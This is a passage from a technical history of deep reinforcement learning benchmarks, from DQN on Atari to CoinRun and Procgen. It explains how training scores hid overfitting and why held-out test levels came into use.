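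In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores gave what Cobbe and colleagues called "an illusion of meaningful progress". The agents did so badly on random levels that the experimenters concluded they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Weak learning cannot explain the result in those games, because the agents had learned to play their training levels.

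Randomness in the rules can't explain the difference either, because Procgen's games are deterministic once the level is set, whether or not the levels come in a fixed order. The fixed order removed variety. It also distributed practice unevenly, because an agent that kept failing on the fourth level would replay the first three in every episode and never see the fifth.

Cobbe and colleagues describe the fixed order as an approximate imitation of Atari training. The imitation is probably closest for games that take the player through a series of set screens, and less close for a game like Breakout, where the ball's path depends on the agent's shots, which adds some variety within a single level. The experiment shows that an agent trained on a fixed sequence can score well with hardly any transferable skill. How far this was true of a particular Atari agent depends on the game and cannot be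 determined from the agent's training score.

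## How agents came to master their training games

A fixed sequence of levels can create a false impression of progress only if agents can learn it. In 2012 agents still failed to learn many Atari games. By 2020 a single algorithm had learned to outscore a human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard collection. In the years between, researchers found ways for agents to learn more from each frame of play, and ways to generate far more frames.

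### Learning from the screen

Before DQN, most reinforcement learning researchers avoided neural networks. TD-Gammon had used one successfully, but similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers had gone less well, and a network's value estimates could grow without limit during training. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recount in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most of the field therefore used linear functions, which were more stable. On Atari games, researchers combined these with hand-designed features of the screen.

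DQN learned directly from the pixels of the last four frames. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Training reduces the squared error

[ r + γ × (max over actions b of Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a) ]²,

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor.

*Experience replay* made this work. An agent that learns from each step as it happens sees a long run of nearly identical screens, and its own policy determines which screens come next. If it begins to favour moving left, most of its new data will come from the left of the screen, which can reinforce its errors. Mnih and colleagues stored the last million steps and trained the network on random samples from them, so each update drew on many different situations. They also counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as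 −1, which let them use the same learning rate in games with very different scoring.

DQN trained on seven games for 10 million frames each. The table shows average scores, except for the human expert, whose score is a median. The third column gives the score of the better of two earlier learning methods.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
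| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The earlier methods scored close to random play in Pong and Breakout, so testing them on altered versions of the games would have shown very little. DQN scored far enough above random play in both games that a drop could be measured.

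The 2015 version of DQN learned 49 games with the same network design and settings. It calculated the target of each update, the first two terms in the formula, with a copy of the network that changed only periodically, which made learning steadier. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN reached more than 75% of a professional player's level in over half of the games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes learning a policy directly from pixels as a major achievement.

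### Parallel actors, PPO and Rainbow

DQN took about eight days to learn a game on a graphics processor (GPU). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a faster algorithm, A3C. It is an *actor-critic* method, which learns both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). It makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate. A3C runs 16 copies of the game at once on an ordinary processor, and all of them update one shared network. Because the copies are usually in different situations, their combined data is varied enough that A3C doesn't need a replay memory.

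A3C's median score from human starting points was 68.2% after one day of training and 116.6% after four, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. DQN's was 47.5% after eight days. Improved versions of DQN had reached medians of up to 127.6%, so on this measure A3C's main advantage was that it needed less time and equipment. With 16 copies, it reached a given score 12.5 times as fast as with one.

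A3C uses each stretch of play once and then discards it. Reusing the data is tempting, but repeated updates from the same data can change the policy so much that its performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to limit the change. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Let A be the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

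min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a probability of 20% turned out well. Raising its probability to 24% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where random play scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping, and the same method without any limit averaged −0.39. They then trained agents on 49 Atari games for 40 million frames each. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games, but a more complicated actor-critic method, ACER, had the highest final score in 28. PPO appealed mainly because it needed only a few extra lines of code. It also learned some games that the other methods had failed to learn,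 such as Kangaroo, where it scored 9,929 and ACER scored 50.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN in one agent. The two most important were replaying a step more often when the network had predicted its outcome badly, and learning from the rewards of several successive steps instead of one. Rainbow's median score over 57 games was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN, and it matched DQN's final performance after only 7 million frames.

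Those scores come from the usual test, in which games begin with do-nothing starts. When games began from human starting points instead, Rainbow's median fell by 70 percentage points to 153% and DQN's fell by 11 to 68%, so the agent that was much better under the usual test also lost more. Hessel and colleagues interpret the gap between an agent's two scores as a sign of how far it has overfitted to its own play.

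### The cost of learning more than one game

A standard training run of 200 million frames gave an agent about 38 days of play, whereas the human expert in the 2013 comparison had practised each game for about two hours. A full Rainbow run took about 10 days on one GPU. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, estimated that training once on each of 61 games would take one GPU more than a year.

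An agent needs much more experience to learn many levels at once than to learn one. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, which introduced a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) trained one PPO policy on all the training levels, with 188 copies of the game running in parallel. Training took hundreds of millions of steps, each four frames long. They estimated that algorithms of the time could make some progress on a single level within a million steps.

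Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *IMPALA* that the best methods could need a billion frames and several days for one task, which made training on tens of tasks at once "too slow to be practical". They therefore separated playing from learning. In their system, hundreds of *actors* only play, and they send records of their play to a central *learner*, whose GPU processes them in large batches.

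The difficulty with this arrangement is that the learner keeps changing the policy, so the actors' data comes from a version that is slightly out of date. IMPALA corrects for this by giving each recorded action the weight

w = min( 1, π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ),

where μ is the policy the actor used and π is the learner's current policy. If the actor chose an action with a probability of 40% and the learner would now choose it with a probability of 10%, the action gets a weight of 0.25. The full correction also uses these weights to limit how far later rewards affect the value of earlier situations. In a laser-tag game, agents averaged 31.3 points with the correction and 5.0 without it.

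With 500 processors and one GPU, IMPALA handled 250,000 frames a second, over 30 times as many as A3C on a single machine. With a small network, it completed 200 million frames of an Atari game in less than an hour. This used far more hardware than a Rainbow run, so it reduced waiting time more than total computation. On a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the performance that A3C had approached after seven and a half days.

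The speed also made deeper networks practical. Espeholt and colleagues compared the usual small network with one that had 15 convolutional layers. When they trained a separate agent for each Atari game, the deeper network raised IMPALA's mean score from 466% to 958%, and A3C's from 286% to 504%. Deeper networks take longer to train, but splitting the learner's work across eight GPUs instead of using one increased the deep network's training speed from 30,000 to 210,000 frames a second.

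They then trained one agent on all 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames for each game. At Rainbow's speed on one GPU, that much play would have taken about 570 days. The agent's median score was 59.7% and its mean was 177%. Separate agents for each game had a mean of 958%, so learning such different games together lowered scores. On the 30 three-dimensional tasks, which had more in common, one agent trained on all of them scored slightly higher than separate agents (46.5% against 44.5%).

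Even the agent that learned all 57 games played only those games in its evaluation. Its score shows that one network could learn many skills, but not that any of them would transfer to a new game.

### Above the human benchmark in every game

The strongest agents still failed completely at a few games. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but no better than random play in Venture. A few enormous scores can hide such failures in an average. An agent that scores 1,000% in one game and 0% in another has a mean of 500%. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reported a mean that limits each game's score to between 0% and 100%, which would give the same agent 50%.

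Their agent addressed two kinds of difficulty. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points, so random exploration almost never succeeds. Agent57 adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

training reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus.

A large β encourages exploration, while β = 0 leaves only the game's own reward.

The other difficulty is delayed reward. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the player learns the score only at the end of a run. An algorithm with discount factor γ multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, so an early missed gate has almost no effect on learning. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for about 90%, but using that discount factor in every game made an earlier agent very unstable.

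Agent57 learns 32 policies with different combinations of β and γ. Before each episode, a controller picks one of them, usually favouring those that have recently scored well in the actual game. This lets the agent adjust its exploration and discount factor to the game and to the stage of training.

Agent57 exceeded the human benchmark in all 57 games, while MuZero did so in 51. Agent57 passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing. MuZero had a higher median score, at 2,382% against 1,933%, so Agent57 was the most consistent agent but not the strongest in a typical game. The reported scores also flatter Agent57 somewhat, because Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six runs and reported the average's highest point during training.

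The table converts the training runs in this history into playing time.

| Training run | Frames | Playing time at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| DQN in 2013, one game | 10 million | 46 hours |
| Rainbow, one game | 200 million | 38 days |
| IMPALA, one agent for 57 games | 11.4 billion | 6 years |
| Agent57, until it passed the benchmark in Skiing | 78 billion | 41 years |

Later agents needed fewer frames of training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a newer agent, MEME. After 200 million frames, MEME scored 217,587 in Asteroids, about twice what Agent57 had scored after 90 billion, but in Alien it scored only about a sixth as much as Agent57.

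### When a high training score stops being informative

If an agent can't find the cheese in the 200 mazes it practised on, it has neither memorized those mazes nor learned to solve mazes in general. A high training score could come from either memorization or general skill. Training scores could therefore rule out many agents when most of them failed, but fewer as more succeeded.

The same score can support very different conclusions about an agent. In the maze experiments of 2018, agents trained on ten mazes and agents trained on 10,000 both earned perfect training returns. Google Research described DQN's tunnel through the wall in Breakout as a "surprisingly far-sighted" strategy, but other agents trained on Breakout aimed for the same spot even when a nearly finished tunnel was open elsewhere.

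In some games, high scores no longer even showed which agent was better. Researchers usually stopped an episode after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that several leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived until time ran out. In Asterix, the score counter reset to zero at a million points, so an almost perfect agent could finish with any score below that and appear worse than a weaker one.

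Nichol and colleagues opened their 2018 report by saying it had become clear that deep reinforcement learning could solve difficult problems given a good reward function and "unlimited time to interact with the environment". They wanted agents that could also use earlier experience to learn new tasks faster, and they criticized the tendency to "train on the test set". They saw no strong reason to think an agent with unlimited practice on every new level would need earlier experience, since it could learn each level from scratch. We can't tell from such an agent's score whether it started the level with any useful skill. The report is good evidence of why this team wanted separate test levels, but it doesn't establish why others did.

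### How good the agents really were

"Mastery" may overstate what these agents achieved. Toromanoff and colleagues argued that the usual human benchmark was far below the best human play. On the scale where that benchmark is 100%, the median human world record was about 4,400%. They proposed a scale where random play is 0% and the world record is 100%. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2% on this scale. When they retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and other stricter rules, its median fell to 2.6%. An improved version, tested without a time limit, reached a median of 3.1% and beat the record in 4 of 58 games.

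Some failures came from the training method. Because DQN and its successors counted every positive reward as 1, an agent playing Bowling learned to avoid strikes. Knocking the pins down one at a time earned it more rewards than the single large reward for a series of strikes. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it until time ran out.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accepted that the human benchmark might underestimate what people can do, and that all current algorithms were far from optimal in some games. They still defended the benchmark as a standard of "reasonable performance".

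This criticism undermines claims that agents were superhuman, but it weakens the case for held-out tests much less. Those tests only require an agent that plays clearly better than chance, as DQN did in Breakout, regardless of the world record. The criticism does show that training scores had not reached their ceiling in most games, so researchers could still use them to compare how well agents played a particular game. But higher scores would not have shown whether an agent's skill was general or narrow, since an agent could in principle match a world record by memorizing one fixed game.

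### Some mastery was enough

Agents did not have to master every game before researchers could test them in separate environments. Held-out experiments with neural-network agents spread in 2018, using tasks that agents could already learn, such as grid mazes, pole balancing and Space Invaders. At that time, agents were still far from mastering the hardest Atari games. In 2017, PPO averaged 42 points in Montezuma's Revenge and zero in Venture. In 2019, a year before Agent57, Toromanoff and colleagues still described Montezuma's Revenge as unsolved by general algorithms.

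However, good training scores alone don't explain when tests in separate environments spread, because DQN outscored a human expert in Breakout, Enduro and Pong in 2013, long before such tests were common. The computation needed for training probably explains part of the delay. Running a frozen policy for a few hundred episodes takes little computation, but an agent usually has to train on many levels before it has much chance of succeeding on new ones, and that was hard to do before large-scale parallel training.

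Researchers also needed suitable levels. Nichol and colleagues observed that Atari games differ so much that what an agent learns in one may help it little in another. An agent would probably fail at Seaquest however well it had learned Pong, so its failure would not show how well it had learned. Mazes were more suitable. In 2016, Mnih and colleagues had already trained an A3C agent in three-dimensional mazes, with a new random maze for every episode. The agent scored about 50 points per one-minute episode by collecting apples worth 1 point and entering portals worth 10. It could not have done this by memorizing one layout, so even its training score was evidence of a general strategy for exploring mazes.

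## Building levels that agents could learn and still fail on

Researchers joked about testing agents in their training environments before a practical alternative existed. In 2017 Jacob Andreas, a machine learning researcher, wrote on Twitter that deep reinforcement learning was popular because it was the only area of machine learning where it was "socially acceptable to train on the test set". Blog posts about the weaknesses of reinforcement learning repeated the line in early 2018. That April, Nichol and colleagues made the same complaint seriously when they introduced their benchmark of Sonic the Hedgehog games. In December, Pineau (2018) asked a conference audience in *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* whether a version of the joke was myth or fact, and answered "Not necessarily!"

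The joke was still largely accurate. Pineau's team had surveyed 50 reinforcement learning papers from that year's NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. Only five (10%) evaluated agents on any kind of held-out test set. If the 50 papers were a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Pineau proposed a checklist that asked authors, among other things, to explain how they had divided their samples among training, validation and testing.

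Following that advice required suitable environments, and Atari games were too few and too different from one another. Pineau added that many popular benchmarks had few starting states, few actions and no randomness, which made them easy to memorize. Several teams tried to build better environments in 2018, and their first attempts show why this was difficult.

### Sonic and its eleven test levels

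Nichol and colleagues took 58 levels from three Sonic games, in which the player runs and jumps towards the right-hand end of each level. The games group their levels, called acts, into zones. Acts in the same zone mostly share scenery and objects but have different layouts. To make the test set, the team randomly picked 11 zones with more than one act, then one act from each. They used the other 47 levels for training. An agent tested on the second act of Green Hill Zone could therefore have trained on the first and third, which have most of the same scenery and objects.

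An agent earns up to 9,000 points for its progress to the right and up to 1,000 more for finishing quickly. Because almost every step forward brings some reward, existing algorithms could start learning a new level without a lucky discovery. The levels were still hard to finish. In one, the player has to turn back and run left for a long stretch, a detour that takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds.

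An agent could train on the 47 levels for as long as its designer liked, then practise on each test level for a million steps, or about 18.5 hours of play, so the test was not zero-shot. The agent's score was its average return over all the episodes in those million steps, which penalized slow learning. Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than playing a new level with no practice but harder than playing it with unlimited practice.

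They compared agents that had trained on the 47 levels ("joint" training) with agents that started each test level from scratch. They also wrote a simple program called JERK, which ignores the screen. It runs right while jumping at random, backs up when it gets stuck, and replays its best-scoring sequences of moves more and more often. Four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

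| Player | Experience before the test | Average score during the test | Score at the end of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 hours on training levels | 7,438 | – |
| PPO | 47 training levels | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow | 47 training levels | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| JERK | None | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| PPO | None | 1,489 | 1,755 |

Joint training more than doubled PPO's score, so the agent had learned something on the training levels that helped on the test levels. Rainbow gained much less, and by the end of the test it scored about the same with or without joint training. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that their best result with transfer was not much better than their best without it. All the agents scored far below the human players, who had spent much less time on each level.

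### Why progress on Sonic was hard to measure

Christopher Hesse and John Schulman worked on the Sonic benchmark and later co-authored the Procgen paper with Cobbe and other colleagues. They wrote that agents had struggled to generalize from the few Sonic training levels and that "progress was hard to measure". They did not elaborate, but the published scores for individual levels suggest two reasons.

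The 11 Sonic test levels are too few to compare methods reliably. PPO with joint training beat Rainbow without it by an average of 379 points, but it scored higher on six levels and lower on five, and Green Hill Zone alone accounted for 58% of its overall lead. If we treat the 11 levels as a sample of possible Sonic levels, the standard error of the average difference is about 304 points. The lead is only 1.2 times that, so Rainbow could easily have come out ahead on another 11 levels.

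Results also varied widely between levels. On the Green Hill test level, PPO with joint training averaged 8,769 points, above the human average of 8,166. On the Star Light test level, PPO with joint training averaged 1,445, while PPO without earlier training averaged 2,134, so the earlier training may have hurt its performance there. When results differ this much, the average across levels can rise because a method has improved on only one of them.

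The other reason is that the agents had only partly learned the training levels. After hundreds of millions of steps, PPO averaged 5,084 points on them. It scored over 9,000 on nine of the 47 levels and under 3,000 on 16. When such an agent fails on a new level, the tester can't easily tell whether it failed to transfer its skills or never learned the skills it needed.

Longer training did not solve the problem. After about 50 million steps of joint training, PPO kept improving on the training levels but no longer on the test levels. Its zero-shot scores had almost stopped rising after the first few million steps. More training levels were the obvious remedy, but the games had a fixed number of acts, and the team had already excluded those that were only boss fights or did not fit the reward rule.

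### Other ways of separating training from testing

Other researchers in 2018 made held-out environments by changing existing ones. Farebrother and colleagues used the alternative modes of Atari games, Packer and colleagues varied the physical parameters of control tasks, and Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used separate random seeds. According to Cobbe and colleagues' summary of the seed experiments, agents trained on more seeds generalized better.

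These methods were simple to apply but limited. An Atari game has only a few modes, so it allows few tests. The physical parameters can take unlimited values, but a slightly longer pole or heavier cart produces a task very similar to the original. The agent in such a task also observes a few numbers instead of a screen, so the task can't test whether it recognizes familiar objects in a new scene.

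Pineau's talk also described a project that replaced the background of Atari games with videos of the real world. The experimenters could train agents on some videos and test them on others, and they could find as many as they needed. Pineau placed this approach between separate random seeds and entirely separate tasks on a "roadmap" towards more general agents. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues later made the same objection to new backgrounds as to sticky actions. An agent that learns to ignore the background can still memorize the rest of the game.

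In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Torrado and colleagues wrote level generators for four games based on classic video games. They varied the difficulty between training and testing, and also tested agents on human-designed levels. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the agents regularly overfitted to the kind of level they trained on, and their success on the human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels. A generator can produce unlimited levels, but they may all share features that human-designed levels lack.

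Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues had already used grid mazes to show that agents could score perfectly on many generated levels and fail on new ones. In December 2018, OpenAI released CoinRun, which applied the same approach to a game that looked more like the ones researchers were used to.

### CoinRun, a game that agents could learn

CoinRun resembles Sonic but is much simpler. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. To generate a level from a seed, the program picks one of three difficulty settings at random and uses that setting to choose such things as the number of sections and the frequency of obstacles. There are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible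 seeds, so a randomly drawn test level is very unlikely to be one of the training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote that they had designed CoinRun "to be tractable for existing algorithms". With enough training levels and time, their agents learned to complete almost every level the generator could produce. Researchers usually want benchmarks that current methods can't solve, but making CoinRun solvable gave the experiment a control that Sonic lacked.

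Suppose an agent trains on 100 levels and completes only two thirds of the new levels in a test. The game might be too hard, the network too small or the training too short. To check, experimenters can train an identical agent for the same number of steps on an unlimited supply of levels. If that agent completes 98% of new levels, none of those explanations holds, and the first agent must have failed because it practised on too few different levels. Nobody could run this comparison with Sonic, which had a limited number of levels.

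Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply with a new level every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The agent with unlimited levels saw about 2 million. If the others played a similar number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times. After training, the researchers measured each agent's performance over 10,000 episodes without further learning. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

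They used two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers from the 2015 version of DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
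| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With 100 training levels, the small network scored 99.45 on the training levels and 66.79 on new ones, a generalization gap of 32.66 points. With 16,000, it scored 89.24 and 87.58, a gap of 1.66. The training score fell by 10 points while the score on new levels rose by 21. Of the small-network agents, the one trained on 100 levels did worst on new levels, but a reader who saw only the training scores, as was the old custom, would have concluded that it was the best.

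A score of 66.79 on new levels is also less impressive than it looks, because an agent that can't see the screen completes about half the levels in the later Procgen version of CoinRun. If this is also true of the original, the agent trained on 100 levels beat blind play by about 49 points on its training levels but by only 17 on new ones, losing about two thirds of its advantage.

With 16,000 training levels, the small network had a tiny gap but still failed on about one new level in eight. It failed almost as often on the levels it had practised, so most of its remaining failures were failures to learn rather than to generalize. The deeper network had a similar gap of 1.83 points with only 4,000 training levels, and it completed nearly 96% of the new levels.

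When both networks had trained on 100 levels, the deeper one did no better than the small one on new levels. With 500 training levels, it did almost 10 points better, although the networks' training scores, 97.85 and 99.16, were only about 1.3 points apart. A larger network apparently could not make up for a severe lack of variety in the training levels, but it made much better use of a moderate amount.

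With an unlimited supply of levels, researchers can also measure generalization without a separate test set. If every training level is new to the agent, its training score measures how well it handles levels it has never played. Cobbe and colleagues accepted this as a reasonable substitute but preferred a fixed training set, because they thought good hyperparameters might make an agent learn faster from unlimited levels without helping it generalize from a limited number. They recommended training on 500 levels when comparing methods.

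### How many levels are enough

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other games, giving the deeper network a memory because neither showed the whole level at once. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and has to find the exit of a maze up to 25 cells wide. With 16,000 training mazes, it completed 99.19% of them but only 87.49% of new ones, a gap of almost 12 points. With the same number of levels in CoinRun, the deeper network's gap was about a quarter of a point. The RandomMazes gap didn't close until the agent trained on about 128,000 mazes.

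CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over a larger level, and the agent earns 1 point for each and 9 more for collecting them all. After 2 billion steps, agents with 100 training levels averaged 14.04 on those levels and 2.22 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the averages were 10.36 and 8.91. With unlimited levels, they were 15.96 and 15.89.

The training score in Platforms first fell as the number of levels increased and then rose above its starting point. The rise differs from the usual pattern in supervised learning, where a model fits its training examples less closely as their number grows. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, because some generated levels are easy and what an agent learns on them helps it with harder ones. An agent trained on few levels can memorize the ones it completes, but it may never complete the rest.

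These agents had not finished learning when Cobbe and colleagues tested them on Platforms after 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, an agent needed about 6 billion steps to reach an average of 20, which the researchers judged close to the best possible. The tests therefore showed clearly how much variety the agents needed, but not how well they could eventually play.

### Regularization becomes useful

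Supervised learning had long used methods that reduce overfitting, known as *regularization*, but researchers rarely used them in deep reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that this was "presumably because they offer no perceivable benefits" when the training and test sets are the same. They credited Farebrother and colleagues with recognizing that the lack of separate test environments had contributed to the lack of regularization.

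The old custom of testing agents on their training levels could hide a method's benefit. Suppose a method lowers an agent's score on its training levels from 99 to 97 but raises its score on new levels from 80 to 86. A researcher who tests only on the training levels will see a 2-point loss and probably discard the method, missing the 6-point gain that a separate test set would show.

Cobbe and colleagues tried four standard methods on agents that had 500 CoinRun levels to train on:

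- *L2 regularization* discourages large weights in the network. The algorithm minimizes its usual loss plus w × Σθᵢ², where the θᵢ are the weights and w sets the strength of the penalty. The best value of w was 0.0001.
- *Dropout* randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. The best rate was 10%.
- *Data augmentation* alters the training images. Here, the experimenters covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours.
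- *Batch normalization* rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread over a batch of training examples.

All four methods improved generalization, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization and took twice as many training steps. Combining the three methods other than dropout gave only slightly better results on new levels than the best of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues thought this might be because the methods address similar causes of overfitting.

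Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these methods. In one experiment, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, the experimenters increased the reward that PPO gives a policy for keeping its choices varied. Both changes improved generalization by a similar amount, but agents learned more slowly, so the experimenters doubled the training time. They had little success combining randomness with the other methods and could not explain why.

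Randomness helped more in this study than in the maze study, where random starts and sticky actions improved returns on new mazes only slightly. The two studies used different games and kinds of randomness. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments and to be smaller in games that are already very random.

Nichol and colleagues ended their Sonic report by asking whether data augmentation and deeper networks like IMPALA's could improve transfer. Within eight months, experiments with CoinRun clearly answered that question for one simple game, because thousands of test levels made differences of a few percentage points measurable.

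### Procgen and its sixteen games

When Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen in 2019, they pointed out that one game was not enough to support general conclusions about learning algorithms. The suite contains CoinRun and 15 other games, many modelled on older video games. The player might be a bunny looking for a carrot, a starship flying through caves, or a small fish that grows by eating smaller ones. Every game has its own level generator, which also varies the backgrounds and the appearance of objects.

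The designers set the difficulty so that a standard PPO agent would make significant progress within 200 million steps. They made the games playable with little memory and without special exploration methods, because needing either is a common obstacle to learning. More than 99% of the levels are believed to be solvable, which limits how often an agent fails because a level is impossible.

The games also need little compute. They run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, and training one agent on one game takes about 24 hours on a GPU, so one run of all 16 games takes about 16 days of GPU time. An easier setting with 25 million steps reduces the total to about two days.

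To combine scores from different games, Cobbe and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalized return = (R − R(min)) / (R(max) − R(min)),

where R is the agent's return, R(min) is the return of a blind policy, and R(max) is roughly the highest return that an agent can achieve. In the harder version of heist, R(min) is 2 and R(max) is 10, so a return of 4 becomes (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. The scale subtracts what an agent can earn without looking, so an agent can't get a high average merely because some games give points easily.

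Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Because repeating this experiment for every new method would take a lot of computation, Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 500 levels, near the point where agents began to generalize. The CoinRun results support this choice, because tests on new levels distinguished the small network from the deeper one after training on 500 levels but not after training on 100.

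They had tuned the suite for learnability, but warned that in some games the gap was "relatively small only because both training and test performance are poor".

### Networks that were good enough for Atari

The small network that had learned to play Atari games in 2015, and had done quite well in CoinRun, "almost completely fails to train" on Procgen as a whole. The deeper network learned, and wider versions did better, both when every level was new and when agents trained on only 500 levels. Rainbow, one of the strongest Atari agents of its time, also struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour with its default settings. It improved greatly when the experimenters averaged its updates over eight parallel workers, probably because levels that differ so much give inconsistent signals about how to change the network. PPO was still more reliable across the games.

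These failures support the view that agents had to learn better before some tests on new levels could be informative. If Procgen had been released in 2015, the standard network of the time would have scored low on both training and test levels, and researchers would have learned little from the gap. But a simple enough game could have exposed the problem even with an older network. In CoinRun, the same small network completed 99% of 100 training levels and 67% of new ones, although the agents in this experiment also had PPO, which dates from 2017, and 256 million steps of training.

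Variety also made some games easier to learn. Cobbe and colleagues chose one especially difficult level from each of eight Procgen games and trained a PPO agent on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the agents' average return was zero in all eight. Random actions almost never led to a reward in these levels, which Cobbe and colleagues compared to Montezuma's Revenge, and the agents had no easier levels on which to learn the necessary skills. By training agents on one fixed game, researchers may therefore have made some problems harder, as well as making it impossible to see what the agents had learned.

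### What made the tests informative

In the more successful designs of 2018 and 2019, agents could learn the training levels, and the levels were numerous, were related to one another, and took little compute to run. None of these properties would have been enough alone. Sonic's levels were closely related, but there were too few of them. The Atari collection was fairly large and agents had learned most of its games, but skill at one game helped little in another.

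More training levels give the agent a better chance to learn a general skill, and more test levels make its average score more precise. When PPO and Rainbow were compared on Sonic, the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of about 1,008 points across levels. With 11 test levels, the standard error of the average difference is 1,008/√11, or 304 points. With 1,000 similar levels, it would be 1,008/√1,000, or 32 points, and a lead of 379 points would be clear.

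Test levels must be related to the training levels, which limits how different they can be. CoinRun's test levels have the same rules, controls and objects as its training levels, so an agent that has learned the game has what it needs to complete them. If an agent does well in training but fails on the test levels, it most likely learned the particular training levels instead of the game. If the test levels had introduced a new kind of obstacle, a failure would have been much harder to interpret.

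Researchers could use such tests routinely only if they had enough compute. Training an agent on many levels takes a long run, and comparing methods takes several runs of each. CoinRun's simple graphics and rules helped keep the compute manageable, and Cobbe and colleagues considered this simplicity an advantage for studying generalization. They believed the lessons would carry over to more complex settings, but could not establish this from their experiments.

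Most of what researchers needed to test generalization was available before 2018. Competition organizers had generated hidden winds for simulated helicopters ten years earlier, and by 2016 Mnih and colleagues had trained their maze agent on practically unlimited layouts. To measure how much variety that agent needed, someone would have had to train it on a fixed set of mazes and test it on others, as Cobbe and colleagues later did with CoinRun levels.

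## What a split between training and test levels leaves undecided

When CoinRun agents trained on few levels failed on new ones, the small number of training levels was fairly clearly the cause, because agents trained on more levels did much better. Other held-out scores are harder to interpret. A level may hide something the agent needs to know, which lowers the score however well the agent has learned. A high score can also come from a shortcut that works on every level the generator produces.

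### Levels that hide what the agent needs

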